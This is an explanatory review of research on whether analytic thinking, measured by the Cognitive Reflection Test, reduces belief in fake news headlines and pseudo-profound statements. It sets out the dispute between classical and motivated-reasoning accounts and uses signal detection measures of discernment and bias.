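# Analytic thinking and susceptibility to deception and misinformation

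## The question and how it is measured

Analytic thinking is a person's lasting tendency to check a first impression by reasoning. Psychologists have studied how it relates to belief in falsehoods and nonsense, including invented news headlines, conspiracy theories, paranormal claims and sentences that sound deep but mean nothing. People who do well on tests of analytic thinking tend to fall for these things less. Interest rose after the 2016 US presidential election. *Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) cites an analysis which found that, in the three months before the vote, the twenty leading fabricated stories drew more likes, shares and comments on Facebook than the twenty leading real ones.

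Psychologists disagree about whether people believe false things because they do not think or because they use thinking to defend their side. Pennycook and Rand's title favors the first explanation. *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion, stating in the rest of its title that susceptibility is "better explained by myside bias and partisanship" than by analytical thinking. (Myside bias is the habit of judging information by whether it suits one's own views.) Gawronski, Nahon and Ng (2025), in *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation*, count the idea that partisan bias hardly matters among their myths. The disagreement matters in practice because getting people to slow down should help if they err for lack of thought, but could make them more confident in the same errors if they use thought to defend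 their side.

### Intuition, deliberation and the bat-and-ball problem

Most of this research starts from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into intuition and deliberation. Intuition is quick and takes little attention, while deliberation is slow and takes effort. Stanovich and West (2000) labelled them System 1 and System 2. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, illustrates the difference with a student who sees the maths teacher walk into the classroom. The student recognises the teacher at once, however tired or unmotivated the student is. Finding the square root of 19,163 (138.43), by contrast, takes a method and the patience to carry it out, and no competing answer comes to mind along the way.

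The interesting cases are those where intuition supplies a wrong answer. In the best-known example, the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, which add up to $1.10.

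In a passage that appears in drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), Kahneman and Frederick attribute the appeal of the wrong answer to how easily $1.10 splits into a dollar and 10 cents. Pennycook and Rand cite an earlier sample in which 65% of people answered 10 cents. Yet nearly everyone can do the arithmetic, and Frederick observed that people who avoid "10 cents" almost always give the right answer, so the main difficulty is noticing the error.

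Frederick combined this problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test, or CRT. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, though many people say 24.

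Frederick had several reasons to believe that the tempting answer comes to mind first and that people then either keep or reject it. The tempting answers were by far the most common errors. On paper copies, people sometimes crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5 cents beside it, but never the reverse. People who had answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who had answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had been tempted by 10 cents themselves. People also did much better on a version with less round numbers, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. No answer comes to mind immediately, so people work it out (the bagel costs 12 cents).

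The three questions are harder than they look. Among 3,428 people in 35 studies, mostly students at American universities, the average score was 1.24 out of 3. A third got none right and 17% got all three. Averages ranged from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where only 48% had a perfect score. Psychologists call people who stop at the first answer cognitive misers, because they use as little mental effort as they can. In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011) concluded from Frederick's figures that high ability does not guarantee that people will avoid the error.

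### What else the test may measure

Deliberation is thinking over a judgment on a particular occasion. Analytic thinking is the tendency to deliberate across occasions, and the CRT is its usual measure. But the test may not measure only this tendency. Frederick's description of what it measures includes both ability and disposition: an "ability or disposition" to hold back the first response that comes to mind. A person might fail the test because they are hasty or because they are weak at arithmetic.

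In Frederick's own data, CRT scores correlated more strongly with tests of ability than with how much people said they enjoyed thinking. The correlation was 0.44 with the SAT, an American college entrance examination (0.46 with the mathematical half and 0.24 with the verbal half), and 0.43 with the Wonderlic, a short test of general ability that employers use. It was only 0.22 with the "need for cognition" scale, which measures enjoyment of thinking by questionnaire, although such self-reports are not the best evidence of who actually thinks.

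Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, took the sceptical view furthest. In two studies, they used people's answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) to estimate their numerical skill and their tendency to detect a wrong intuition. Numerical skill accounted for the test's power to predict good decisions, and the tendency to detect wrong intuitions added nothing. Pennycook and Ross (2016) pointed out in a commentary that Sinayev and Peters had set their numeracy hypothesis against a rival view in which numerical ability is an "irrelevant detail". That view is extreme, since a researcher can accept that the CRT requires some arithmetic and still think that it also requires people to question their first answer.

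The most thorough attempt to settle whether the CRT is just a maths test is an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree about what it will find. Attali and Bar-Hillel, who had argued that it is, joined Frederick, Kahneman and Meyer to compare an eight-item CRT with eight ordinary maths questions of similar difficulty in a sample of 4,407. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) reports a high correlation of 0.75 between the two tests. But while the maths test better predicted numeracy, the CRT better predicted every other outcome they examined, including choices about delay and risk, answers to trick questions without any maths, and scores on a scale of beliefs about evolution, religion, the paranormal and meaningless aphorisms.

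In their second test, the team told people which answers they had got wrong and let them try again, and the average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8. People who have been told that an answer is wrong no longer need to doubt it themselves, so second-chance scores mostly measure whether they can do the sum. If the CRT's predictive power comes from readiness to doubt, second-chance scores should predict less. They did predict people's choices and answers to the trick questions less well, and they predicted mathematical skill better. For the beliefs scale, however, the second chance made no overall difference. Beliefs matter most for credulity, so this part of the case is weaker than the rest. A separate statistical model does support it, because only the non-mathematical trick questions predicted beliefs when maths scores were also included. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest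 claims depend on correcting the correlations for measurement error.

Another problem is that the test questions are well known. Frederick's paper has more than 5,000 citations, according to the blog post *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, and people who take online surveys for money see the same questions repeatedly. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, warned that many participants already know the items, which adds noise to the scores. Their alternative form relies less on numbers. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) give a sample item in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*: if you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in? The tempting answer is first, but the correct answer is second. Pennycook and Rand gave people both the alternative form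 and a reworded version of Frederick's problems, and the scores correlated at 0.57, which is respectable for such short tests but too low to treat them as interchangeable.

There is some doubt even about whether the CRT measures a tendency to stop and think. People who reflect should take longer over the questions and describe themselves as careful. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) reports no link between CRT scores and time spent on the items, or between CRT scores and self-rated diligence, perfectionism or prudence. The result on time conflicts with earlier work. On balance, the CRT seems to measure reflection along with a fair amount of mathematical and general ability. A correlation between CRT scores and belief in falsehoods is therefore evidence about what kind of person believes falsehoods, but much weaker evidence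 about whether a few more seconds of thought would help anyone.

### Two accounts and their predictions

According to the classical reasoning account, deliberation generally makes beliefs more accurate. People first judge a claim by intuition, often too credulously, and correct some of their mistakes when they deliberate. Pennycook and Rand collect several findings that fit this account. Analytic thinkers are more sceptical of the paranormal and of conspiracy theories, and more likely to accept evolution and some other scientific claims.

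According to the motivated reasoning account, whose leading advocate is the legal scholar Dan Kahan, people instead use deliberation to defend beliefs that suit their group, and those who reason best do this best. The account's premise is that political beliefs partly signal group membership, so a person who gives up the wrong one may lose standing among friends. The evidence comes from disputes such as climate change and gun control, where the more analytic members of opposing camps have been found to disagree more than the less analytic ones. If reasoning simply corrected errors, one would expect the more analytic members to disagree less.

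The two accounts share many predictions, so the choice of headlines matters. A concordant headline favours the reader's political side, and a discordant one favours the other. The accounts predict the following responses from a more analytic reader, compared with a less analytic reader with the same politics.

| Headline | Classical reasoning account | Motivated reasoning account |
|---|---|---|
| False, concordant | Believes it less | Believes it more |
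| False, discordant | Believes it less | Believes it less |
| True, concordant | Believes it more | Believes it more |
| True, discordant | Believes it more | Believes it less |

The classical and motivated accounts are usually tested with false concordant headlines, meaning false headlines that suit the reader's politics. A false story that flatters Donald Trump can't distinguish the accounts when the readers are Democrats, since both predict that careful Democrats will reject it. Pennycook and Rand used a headline claiming that Hillary Clinton was drunk on election night and got physical with two of her aides. The classical account predicts that careful Trump supporters will find this less believable than careless ones do, because it is implausible. The motivated account predicts that they will find it more believable, because they are better at thinking of reasons why it might be true.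 Pennycook and Rand's own surveys supported the classical account.

The motivated account holds that people favour their own side because they want to, and that deliberation makes this favouritism worse. These two claims need separate evidence. The first has long had a rival explanation, that partisans know different things. Someone who has read for years about one party's scandals has some grounds for believing the next one. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, 2026) addressed this by assigning people to sides at random. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes it, Americans took a sham personality test that put them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged statements such as one that Spain has had more Nobel laureates than Greece. Across two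 experiments with 1,411 people, participants accepted statements that flattered their new team more readily than statements that flattered the other, though the teams did not differ in prior knowledge.

That is good evidence that allegiance alone can bias a judgment. It does not show that the bias grows with more thought, which is where the motivated and classical accounts disagree. On another view, the coherence account, deliberation brings a judgment into line with whatever the person already believes, true or not.

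### Telling true from false, and merely doubting

Whether thinking makes beliefs more accurate depends on how one measures accuracy. Researchers show people both true and false items and calculate discernment, which is belief in true items minus belief in false ones. If they counted only the false headlines a person believes, someone who believes nothing would get a perfect score. That person has a discernment of zero, as does someone who believes everything, because neither distinguishes true items from false ones.

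But discernment does not distinguish those two people from each other, so many researchers have turned to signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed for studies of perception. Suppose that every headline gives a reader some impression of how true it is. True headlines seem truer on average than false ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, since some true stories are odd and some false ones plausible. The reader sets a cut-off and judges every headline above it true. The reader's answers then depend on how far apart the two sets of impressions are and where the cut-off is.

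Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, set out the standard formulas. Let H be the share of true items that a person judges true, and F the share of false items that the person judges true. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, larger shares become positive, and smaller ones negative. The first quantity, d′ (read "d-prime"), measures discrimination ability, which is how well a person tells true items from false ones, regardless of how readily they say "true" in general. A d′ of 0 means the person is guessing, while someone who accepts 99% of true items and 1% of false ones has a d′ of 4.65. The second quantity, c, measures response bias, a general leaning towards one answer.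 It is negative when the person leans towards "true" and positive when they lean towards "false".

A hypothetical example shows why both measures are useful. Anna accepts 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, while Ben accepts 60% of true headlines and 20% of false ones. Ben believes half as many falsehoods as Anna, so a study that used only false headlines would make him look like a much better judge. For Anna, z(H) is 0.842 and z(F) is −0.253, which gives a d′ of 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10, and a c of −½ × 0.589, or −0.29. For Ben, z(H) is 0.253 and z(F) is −0.842, which gives the same d′ of about 1.10 but a c of +0.29. They are equally good at telling true headlines from false ones, but Ben says "false" more often. Given 100 true and 100 false headlines, Anna believes 40 falsehoods and rejects 20 truths, while Ben believes 20 falsehoods and rejects 40 truths, so each gets 60 wrong.

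Two more readers fill out the picture.

| Reader | True items accepted (H) | False items accepted (F) | Discernment | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Ben | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| Clara | 95% | 71% | 24 points | 1.09 | −1.10 |
| David | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 1.68 | 0 |

David is better than Anna or Ben at telling true from false. He believes as few falsehoods as Ben while still accepting every truth that Anna accepts, so his d′ is higher than theirs. Belief in false items can fall because people get better at telling true from false, as with David, or because they doubt more of everything, as with Ben.

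Clara's example shows how a discernment score can mislead. She separates true from false about as well as Anna and Ben do, but she is so trusting that the gap between her two percentages shrinks to 24 points. Ratings on a scale can mislead in the same way. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, modelled readers who rate headlines from 1 to 7 and who all separate true from false equally well. The difference between their average ratings for true and false headlines was 1.00 for readers who spread their ratings over the scale, 1.18 for those reluctant to give high ratings and 2.18 for those who mostly used the two ends. Higham had met the same problem when he moved from Canada to Britain, where marks run lower. He re-marked a batch of essays and lowered the average from about 70% to about 62%, though his opinion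 of them had not changed. So when a study reports better discernment from ratings alone, some of the improvement may come from a change in how people used the scale.

Whether Ben's doubt helps him depends on what he reads. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 claims he meets are false. He will believe 10 of the false claims and reject 380 of the true ones, while Anna would believe 20 and reject 190. Ben therefore believes 10 fewer falsehoods than Anna but rejects 190 more truths, which leaves him better off only if believing a falsehood harms him more than 19 times as much as rejecting a truth. That may well be the case for an email that asks for his bank password, but it probably isn't for the morning's news.

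Suppose a reader accepts 80% of true and 40% of false headlines that agree with their politics (concordant), and 60% of true and 20% of false headlines that don't (discordant). This reader is biased, but distinguishes true from false equally well in both sets. Partisan bias of this kind is a difference in c, the threshold for accepting a headline, between concordant and discordant headlines. It can occur at any level of d′, the measure of discrimination, and this changes the dispute between the two accounts. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, treat partisan bias as one of three separate reasons people believe falsehoods, together with poor discrimination and a low threshold for accepting claims in general.

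Batailler and colleagues express the rival predictions in these terms. If deliberation improves accuracy, people with higher CRT scores should have a higher d′. If people favour their own side, c should be lower for concordant headlines than for discordant ones, regardless of CRT score. If careful thinkers use their skill to defend their side, that gap in c should widen as CRT scores rise. All three could be true of the same people, so it may have been a mistake to ask whether people are lazy or biased, as if they could not be both.

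## Surveys of belief in false headlines

Several surveys of belief in false headlines copy a design that Pennycook and Rand used in January 2017, two months after Donald Trump's election. They recruited 802 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed them thirty headlines formatted like Facebook posts. Fifteen were true and came from mainstream outlets such as NPR and *The Washington Post*. The other fifteen were fabricated and were taken from the fact-checking site Snopes. Each set had five headlines that suited Democrats, five that suited Republicans and five with no political content. In one fabricated headline that suited Democrats, a Pennsylvania federal court granted legal authority to remove Trump from office. In a fabricated headline with no political content, Iceland was paying $5,000 a month to immigrants who married Icelandic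 women.

A separate group of people had rated how much each political headline would favour either party if it were true. The Democratic and Republican headlines were equally far from the middle of the scale, so neither set was more partisan.

Participants rated the accuracy of each headline on a four-point scale and said whether they would share it. They then took both forms of the CRT, seven questions in all. Finally, asked to choose between Hillary Clinton and Trump as president, 483 chose Clinton and 317 chose Trump. The table gives the correlations between CRT scores and the accuracy ratings. A negative correlation means that more reflective people believed the headlines less.

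| Headlines | Clinton supporters: false | true | discernment | Trump supporters: false | true | discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat-leaning | −.25 | .13 | .28 | −.12 | .15 | .23 |
| Republican-leaning | −.16 | −.03 | .10 | −.08 | .16 | .20 |
| Neutral | −.16 | .07 | .19 | −.09 | .18 | .23 |

The motivated reasoning account predicts a positive correlation between analytic thinking and belief in false headlines that suit the reader's own side, but neither group showed one. Among Clinton supporters, the correlation for false Democrat-leaning headlines was −.25. Among Trump supporters, the correlation for false Republican-leaning headlines was −.08, which could easily be chance. The Trump supporters' result is weak support for the classical account, which predicts a clearly negative correlation. It counts more heavily against the motivated reasoning account because, with 317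 people, it is compatible with true values between about −.19 and +.03, so any positive correlation is probably very small.

More reflective participants were also better at telling true headlines from false ones, whichever side the headline favoured. Across all participants and headlines, CRT scores correlated with discernment at .27. When Pennycook and Rand controlled for age, gender, education and conservatism, the standardised regression coefficient was .22. They preregistered their main analyses but added the discernment analyses afterwards.

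A correlation of .27 means that differences in CRT scores account for about 7% of the differences in discernment. That is respectable for research on individual differences, for which Pennycook and Rand cite a rule of thumb that .10 is small, .20 medium and .30 large. Many reflective people still believe false headlines, and many unreflective people don't. Although the fabricated headlines got low ratings on average, most participants rated at least some of them as accurate, which counts against Kahan's suggestion that the data show nobody falls for fake news.

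For their second study, Pennycook and Rand used the control groups from five experiments on fact-checking. These 2,644 people had rated twelve true and twelve false political headlines in the summer of 2017, and they brought the total number of participants in the two studies to 3,446. The researchers had deliberately recruited extra conservatives. Among the 1,168 Trump supporters, the correlation between analytic thinking and belief in false Republican-leaning headlines was −.14, which was still small but this time statistically significant. Among Clinton supporters, the correlation for false Democrat-leaning headlines was −.20. Analytic thinking had a correlation of .22 with discernment, and the coefficient was .19 after the same controls.

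The link with true headlines nearly disappeared in this larger sample, where the four correlations ran from −.01 to .08. The more reflective participants did better mainly because they rejected more false headlines. In signal detection terms, a person who accepts fewer false headlines and just as many true ones both discriminates better and is readier to say "false", like David compared with Anna. A 2024 pooled analysis tried to separate these two differences. The surveys suggest that greater doubt can't fully explain the result, because a reader who merely doubted more would also believe fewer true headlines.

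General caution is much clearer in what people said they would share. In the first study, more reflective participants were less willing to share all kinds of headlines, including true ones. Among Clinton supporters, the correlation between reflection and willingness to share Republican-leaning headlines was −.26 for both true and false ones.

### Plausibility and politics

Pennycook and Rand argue that most fabricated stories are far-fetched. People who invent these stories want them to spread, and a story can attract attention without being believable. If careful readers notice that a story is implausible, they should reject it even when it flatters their own candidate.

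To test this, Pennycook and Rand took the 44 political headlines from both studies, half true and half false. For each headline, they calculated how strongly CRT scores correlated with belief in it, separately for Clinton and Trump supporters, which gave 88 correlations. Other people had already rated how likely each headline was to be true, on a scale from 1 to 7, and which party it favoured, so Pennycook and Rand could check whether the effect of reflection on belief depended on a headline's plausibility or on its politics.

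The more plausible a headline was, the more positive the link between scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and belief in the headline. The correlation between plausibility and this link was .80 among Clinton supporters and .82 among Trump supporters. Reflective people tended to believe implausible headlines less than other people did, and plausible ones more. The party that a headline favoured made no significant difference in either group.

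A second analysis, which used the individual ratings, found a small effect of politics among Trump supporters, in the direction the motivated account predicts. The estimated effect of CRT scores on belief rose from −0.21 for the most liberal headlines to +0.06 for the most conservative. It varied much more with plausibility, rising from −0.58 for the least plausible headlines to +0.55 for the most plausible.

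If reflective people judge headlines by plausibility, they have good protection against absurd false stories but little against plausible ones, which they might even believe more readily than other people. The two surveys could not test this properly because, as Pennycook and Rand acknowledge, plausibility and truth mostly went together in their headlines. Few of the headlines were highly plausible, and the relationship was weak in the upper half of the plausibility scale (.30, not quite significant) compared with .65 in the lower half. Pennycook and Rand also thought of the analysis only after finishing the first two studies.

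The result suggests a way to reconcile these surveys with evidence that the more analytic members of opposing camps disagree more about climate change. Most people know too little climate science to check a claim about it, however long they think, and Pennycook and Rand suggest that reflection is unlikely to lead them towards the right answer. An ordinary adult can more easily check a story about a court removing a president against what they already know.

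Kahan suggested instead that being asked about accuracy may make people more objective than usual. In research on science communication, political and religious differences shrink a great deal when questions are about facts instead of personal beliefs. If Kahan is right, the surveys measure how well people can judge headlines when asked, and people may do much worse when scrolling through a feed.

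### Slanted headlines, whole articles and Twitter

Absurd stories may be a poor test of motivated reasoning, since even a determined partisan will struggle to find reasons to believe them. In *Beyond “fake news”*, Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021) therefore added hyperpartisan headlines, which report a real event in a slanted way. One claimed that Trump had said "stupid things" on Fox and that prosecutors had used them in court within two hours. Trump had made remarks on television about his former lawyer, but the headline does not specify them.

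Ross and colleagues recruited 1,973 Americans in June 2018, 996 from Mechanical Turk and 977 from Lucid, a survey supplier that matched its sample to the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and region. Everyone saw ten true, ten false and ten hyperpartisan headlines, with half of each kind favouring each party. A random half of participants said whether each headline described a real event in an "accurate and unbiased way", and the others said whether they would share it. They asked the two questions of separate groups because judging accuracy first makes people more careful about what they share. The table gives the correlations between CRT scores and saying yes to the accuracy question.

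| Sample and preferred candidate | Own side: false | hyperpartisan | true | Other side: false | hyperpartisan | true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, Clinton | −.36 | −.04 | .22 | −.32 | −.26 | .24 |
| Mechanical Turk, Trump | −.35 | −.21 | .22 | −.50 | −.32 | −.21 |
| Lucid, Clinton | −.21 | −.10 | .15 | −.20 | −.25 | .12 |
| Lucid, Trump | −.11 | −.20 | .06 | −.23 | −.15 | −.07 |

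Reflective people were again no more likely to accept false or slanted headlines that suited their side. But reflective Clinton supporters were not significantly less likely to accept the slanted ones either. The wording of the question makes these answers hard to interpret. A reader might believe that the event happened and still say no because the headline seems biased.

Among Trump supporters on Mechanical Turk, the more reflective were more likely to accept true headlines that favoured Republicans (.22) and less likely to accept true headlines that favoured Democrats (−.21), as the motivated account predicts. Ross and colleagues concede that these results are "not inconsistent" with it. They suggest several possible explanations, including that reflective conservatives are more prone to motivated reasoning than reflective liberals, and that the group includes many libertarians, who do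 well on the CRT and usually vote Republican. Although the more reflective Trump supporters seem to have been more partisan, they were also better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines favoured Democrats (.32), because belief in those headlines fell with reflection much more for the false ones than for the true ones.

The correlations were weaker in the Lucid sample, which more closely resembles the country as a whole. Participants in that sample did much worse on the CRT and their scores varied less, which would weaken any correlation. Reflection may also matter less among ordinary Americans than among people who do online tasks for money. Ross and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

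In *The role of analytical reasoning and source credibility*, Pehlivanoglu, Lin and colleagues (2021) used whole articles instead of headlines. They had 292 psychology students read six real and six fake articles, on subjects such as crime, religion and school textbooks, for at least a minute each. The students then said whether each article was real or fake and how credible they found it. The researchers repeated the study with another 357 students. In both studies, students with higher scores on the original three-item CRT correctly identified more of the fake articles and found them less credible, but their scores made no difference to how they judged the real ones.

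Pehlivanoglu and colleagues checked whether reflective students simply said "fake" more often, but a further analysis that allowed for this did not support the idea. They suspect, but did not test, that long articles contain more clues, such as bad grammar and odd formatting, and that careful readers notice them. They also randomly labelled each article with the name of a respected or disreputable outlet. In the second study, the less reflective students recognised real articles more often when the outlet was respected, but this effect did not appear in the first study. The researchers did not preregister either study, and their participants were undergraduates with an average age of about 20.

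All these studies asked people to judge items that researchers had picked. Mosleh, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive reflection correlates with behavior on Twitter*, instead studied what people chose to do on Twitter. They gave the seven-item CRT to 1,901 Twitter users, the largest group of them British, and downloaded their public tweets. Professional fact-checkers had already rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, and 728 of the users had linked to at least one of these sites, in a total of 11,295 tweets. Users with higher CRT scores linked to more trustworthy sites. For example, they were more likely to retweet links to the BBC and less likely to retweet links to the *Daily Mail*.

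The effect was small. With controls for education, income, ideology and other characteristics, the coefficient was 0.078 for the CRT and −0.177 for political conservatism. The ratings applied to whole sites, so a true story in the *Daily Mail* counted against the person who shared it. People also share stories for reasons other than believing them. The study is still valuable because it shows that scores on a few puzzles can predict some behaviour outside a survey.

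Some of the other Twitter findings are weaker evidence of gullibility than Mosleh and colleagues suggest. They report that people with low CRT scores tweeted more about "get rich quick" schemes, but the typical words were "win", "enter", "chance", "giveaway" and "prize", which could come from people entering ordinary prize draws rather than falling for scams. They also found a large cluster of accounts that low scorers followed and high scorers tended to avoid, which they call a cognitive echo chamber. The most popular accounts in the cluster included the British shops Poundland, Argos, Morrisons and Superdrug. Its followers also differed from other users in income, age and gender, so the cluster may have more to do with shopping than with reasoning.

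### The dispute over partisan bias

In both of their original studies, Pennycook and Rand found that people were better at telling true from false when the headlines favoured their own side. They took this as evidence against motivated reasoning, which ought to make people worse at judging stories they want to believe. Their 2021 review, *The Psychology of Fake News*, repeated the argument with data from 14 studies. More reflective people had better discernment, and this difference was about twice as large as the difference between politically concordant and discordant headlines. Pennycook and Rand concluded that politics was not the main reason people fail to tell truth from falsehood.

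Gawronski, in *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News*, replied that they had measured bias the wrong way. Partisan bias is a greater readiness to accept stories that suit one's side, true or false, and it can leave discernment unchanged. It makes people more accurate about true stories that suit their side and less accurate about false ones, and it does the reverse for stories that suit the other side.

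On this view, political bias should be measured by overall belief, the average of belief in true and false headlines. Gawronski found a large bias on this measure, using figures read off Pennycook and Rand's chart of pooled data from 15,442 participants. The effect of political concordance on overall belief was about 0.70 in standardised units, compared with about 0.45 for the effect of reflection on discernment.

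Gawronski's definition is better. A referee who is equally good at spotting fouls by both teams is still biased if they give one team the benefit of every doubt. But comparing 0.70 with 0.45 does not show that politics matters more than reasoning, since the two numbers measure effects on different things. The first is relevant to why people believe stories that suit their party, and the second to why they can't tell true stories from false ones.

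Pennycook and Rand had already accepted in their review that people believe news more when it fits their politics. They added that truth mattered more than politics, because people typically believed true stories that favoured the other side much more than false stories that favoured their own. They also noted that partisans may know different things, for instance because some watch Fox News and others MSNBC. Gawronski agreed that this could cause the gap in belief. The experiment with Team Spain and Team Greece suggests that allegiance also has an effect of its own, at least in that artificial setting.

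Pennycook and Rand (2021) maintained their position in *Lack of partisan bias in the identification of fake (versus real) news*. The bracketed words in the title suggest that they were still thinking of people's ability to tell fake news from real. Gawronski has continued to emphasize partisan bias instead. In *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke found that partisan bias was a stronger and more reliable predictor of susceptibility to misinformation than the ability to tell true from false.

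The dispute between the classical and motivated accounts depends more on whether reflection changes partisan bias. Gawronski, citing work by Batailler and colleagues, writes that reflection is associated with better discernment but does not seem to reduce this bias. If so, careful thinkers are better at spotting falsehoods but still favour their own side about as much as anyone else. That fits neither account in its strong form, though it is closer to the classical one, because the motivated account predicts that reflection increases the bias.

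### Open-mindedness, and voters in Hungary

The claim that myside bias and partisanship explain susceptibility better than analytical thinking rests on a survey of 2,622 Americans, who judged ten true headlines and ten false ones written by GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight groups, which differed in question wording or response scale. Participants also answered three CRT questions, a short numeracy test and a question about their political ideology. Finally, they rated their agreement with ten statements about good thinking, such as that people should actively look for reasons why they might be wrong, an attitude psychologists call actively open-minded thinking.

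Open-mindedness was the best predictor of discernment, followed by political ideology (conservatives did worse), numeracy, and the CRT. With all four in one model, the CRT predicted discernment in only one of the eight groups, the one that judged headlines simply as "real" or "fake".

This is a problem for the claim that the CRT predicts susceptibility whatever the headlines and the scale, but less of one for the classical account. The researchers treat low open-mindedness as a sign of myside bias, but the questionnaire asks people how one ought to think, and someone who believes in looking for their own mistakes sounds reflective. Pennycook and Rand count questionnaires about thinking style as evidence for their own account. The result for ideology doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows that conservatives judged these headlines less accurately than liberals, not that people on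 both sides favour their own. The survey also used only three CRT questions where Pennycook and Rand used seven, and shorter tests give noisier scores. The choice of headlines may also matter, because if GPT-2's inventions were less far-fetched than the stories on Snopes, the plausibility analysis would predict a weaker link with the CRT. The survey had no separate ratings of plausibility to check this.

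A Hungarian survey from April 2021 followed the original design much more closely. Its 991 participants were representative of Hungarian adults who use the internet at least once a week. They rated fifteen true and fifteen false headlines, some of which favoured Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government, some the opposition and some neither. One of the neutral false headlines was that telepathy exists and anyone can learn it. CRT scores correlated with discernment at .27, as in the first American study. Among both government and opposition voters, the more reflective were no more likely than the less reflective to believe false headlines that favoured their own side.

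Discernment rose slightly more steeply with CRT scores among opposition voters than among government voters. For political headlines, discernment correlated more strongly with which side a person supported (.30) than with CRT scores (.21), whereas for nonpolitical headlines it correlated much more strongly with CRT scores (.28) than with the side supported (.06).

The researchers think the Hungarian media may explain this. The government had gained control of most news outlets over about twelve years, and these outlets regularly carried disinformation. The researchers suggest that propaganda left government voters less motivated to think critically about the news. A simpler possibility is that it changed what they believed. Someone who has heard a false claim on the evening news for years will find a headline that repeats it plausible, and careful thought may only confirm the impression,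 as the coherence account would predict. The survey can't distinguish the two explanations because it measured neither people's motivation nor their prior beliefs about the stories.

### What the correlations leave open

Knowledge is the most obvious alternative explanation for all of these results. A reader who knows that federal courts don't remove presidents can dismiss the Pennsylvania story without reflection. If people with high CRT scores also tend to know more about politics, they will do better on political headlines even if they think no harder about them. Pennycook and Rand tested part of this explanation by excluding headlines that participants said they had seen before, and the correlation with discernment was still .24. Reflective people had therefore not merely seen more of the stories, but this test doesn't address general knowledge, such as how courts work. The 2021 review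 reports that people who know more about politics are better at judging political news, and that people who know more basic science are better at judging claims about COVID-19.

Education explains only part of the link. In the first American study, controlling for education and other characteristics reduced the figure for the CRT from .27 to .22. In Hungary, it fell from .27 to .15 after controlling for factors that included education, partisanship and familiarity with the internet. Education was then a slightly stronger predictor than the CRT. Years of schooling are a crude measure of what someone has learned, so much of the difference in knowledge remains after controlling for them.

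General ability is harder to rule out, because CRT scores partly reflect it. Pennycook and Rand pointed to earlier research in which the CRT predicted religious belief, moral judgments and other outcomes even when researchers controlled for numeracy and ability. They had not shown the same for headlines, and said future work would have to establish whether the disposition to think, rather than the ability, was responsible. Their later review adds that the Berlin Numeracy Test, which measures skill with probabilities, gives the same pattern as the CRT. They present this as further support for the role of reasoning, but it is equally a reason to suspect that the survey results reflect ability.

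Carelessness could also produce a correlation, since people who rush through a survey will do badly on both the puzzles and the headlines. Pennycook and Rand rescored the CRT by counting the tempting wrong answers instead of the right ones, and the results were similar, so participants who answered everything at random are unlikely to explain the correlation. People who read quickly and took the first answer that came to mind still could, but they are the people the classical account is about.

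Surveys can't control for every other factor, and they can't show whether the same person would have judged a headline differently after thinking longer. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning how much time people get to think.

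## Ratings of meaningless statements that sound profound

People who follow the news have an advantage in judging headlines, however carefully they think, but most of it disappears when a sentence makes no factual claim. For example, "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" is grammatical and sounds deep, but a computer assembled it from a list of impressive words, and no fact could show it to be true or false. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) examines who finds such sentences profound.

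Researchers took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements that people make to impress, without caring whether they are true. Liars care about the truth, because they want to lead others away from it. A car dealer is lying if he says that a car has had one owner when he knows it has had four. If he says it because it sounds good and has never looked at the papers, he is bullshitting, even if the claim is true.

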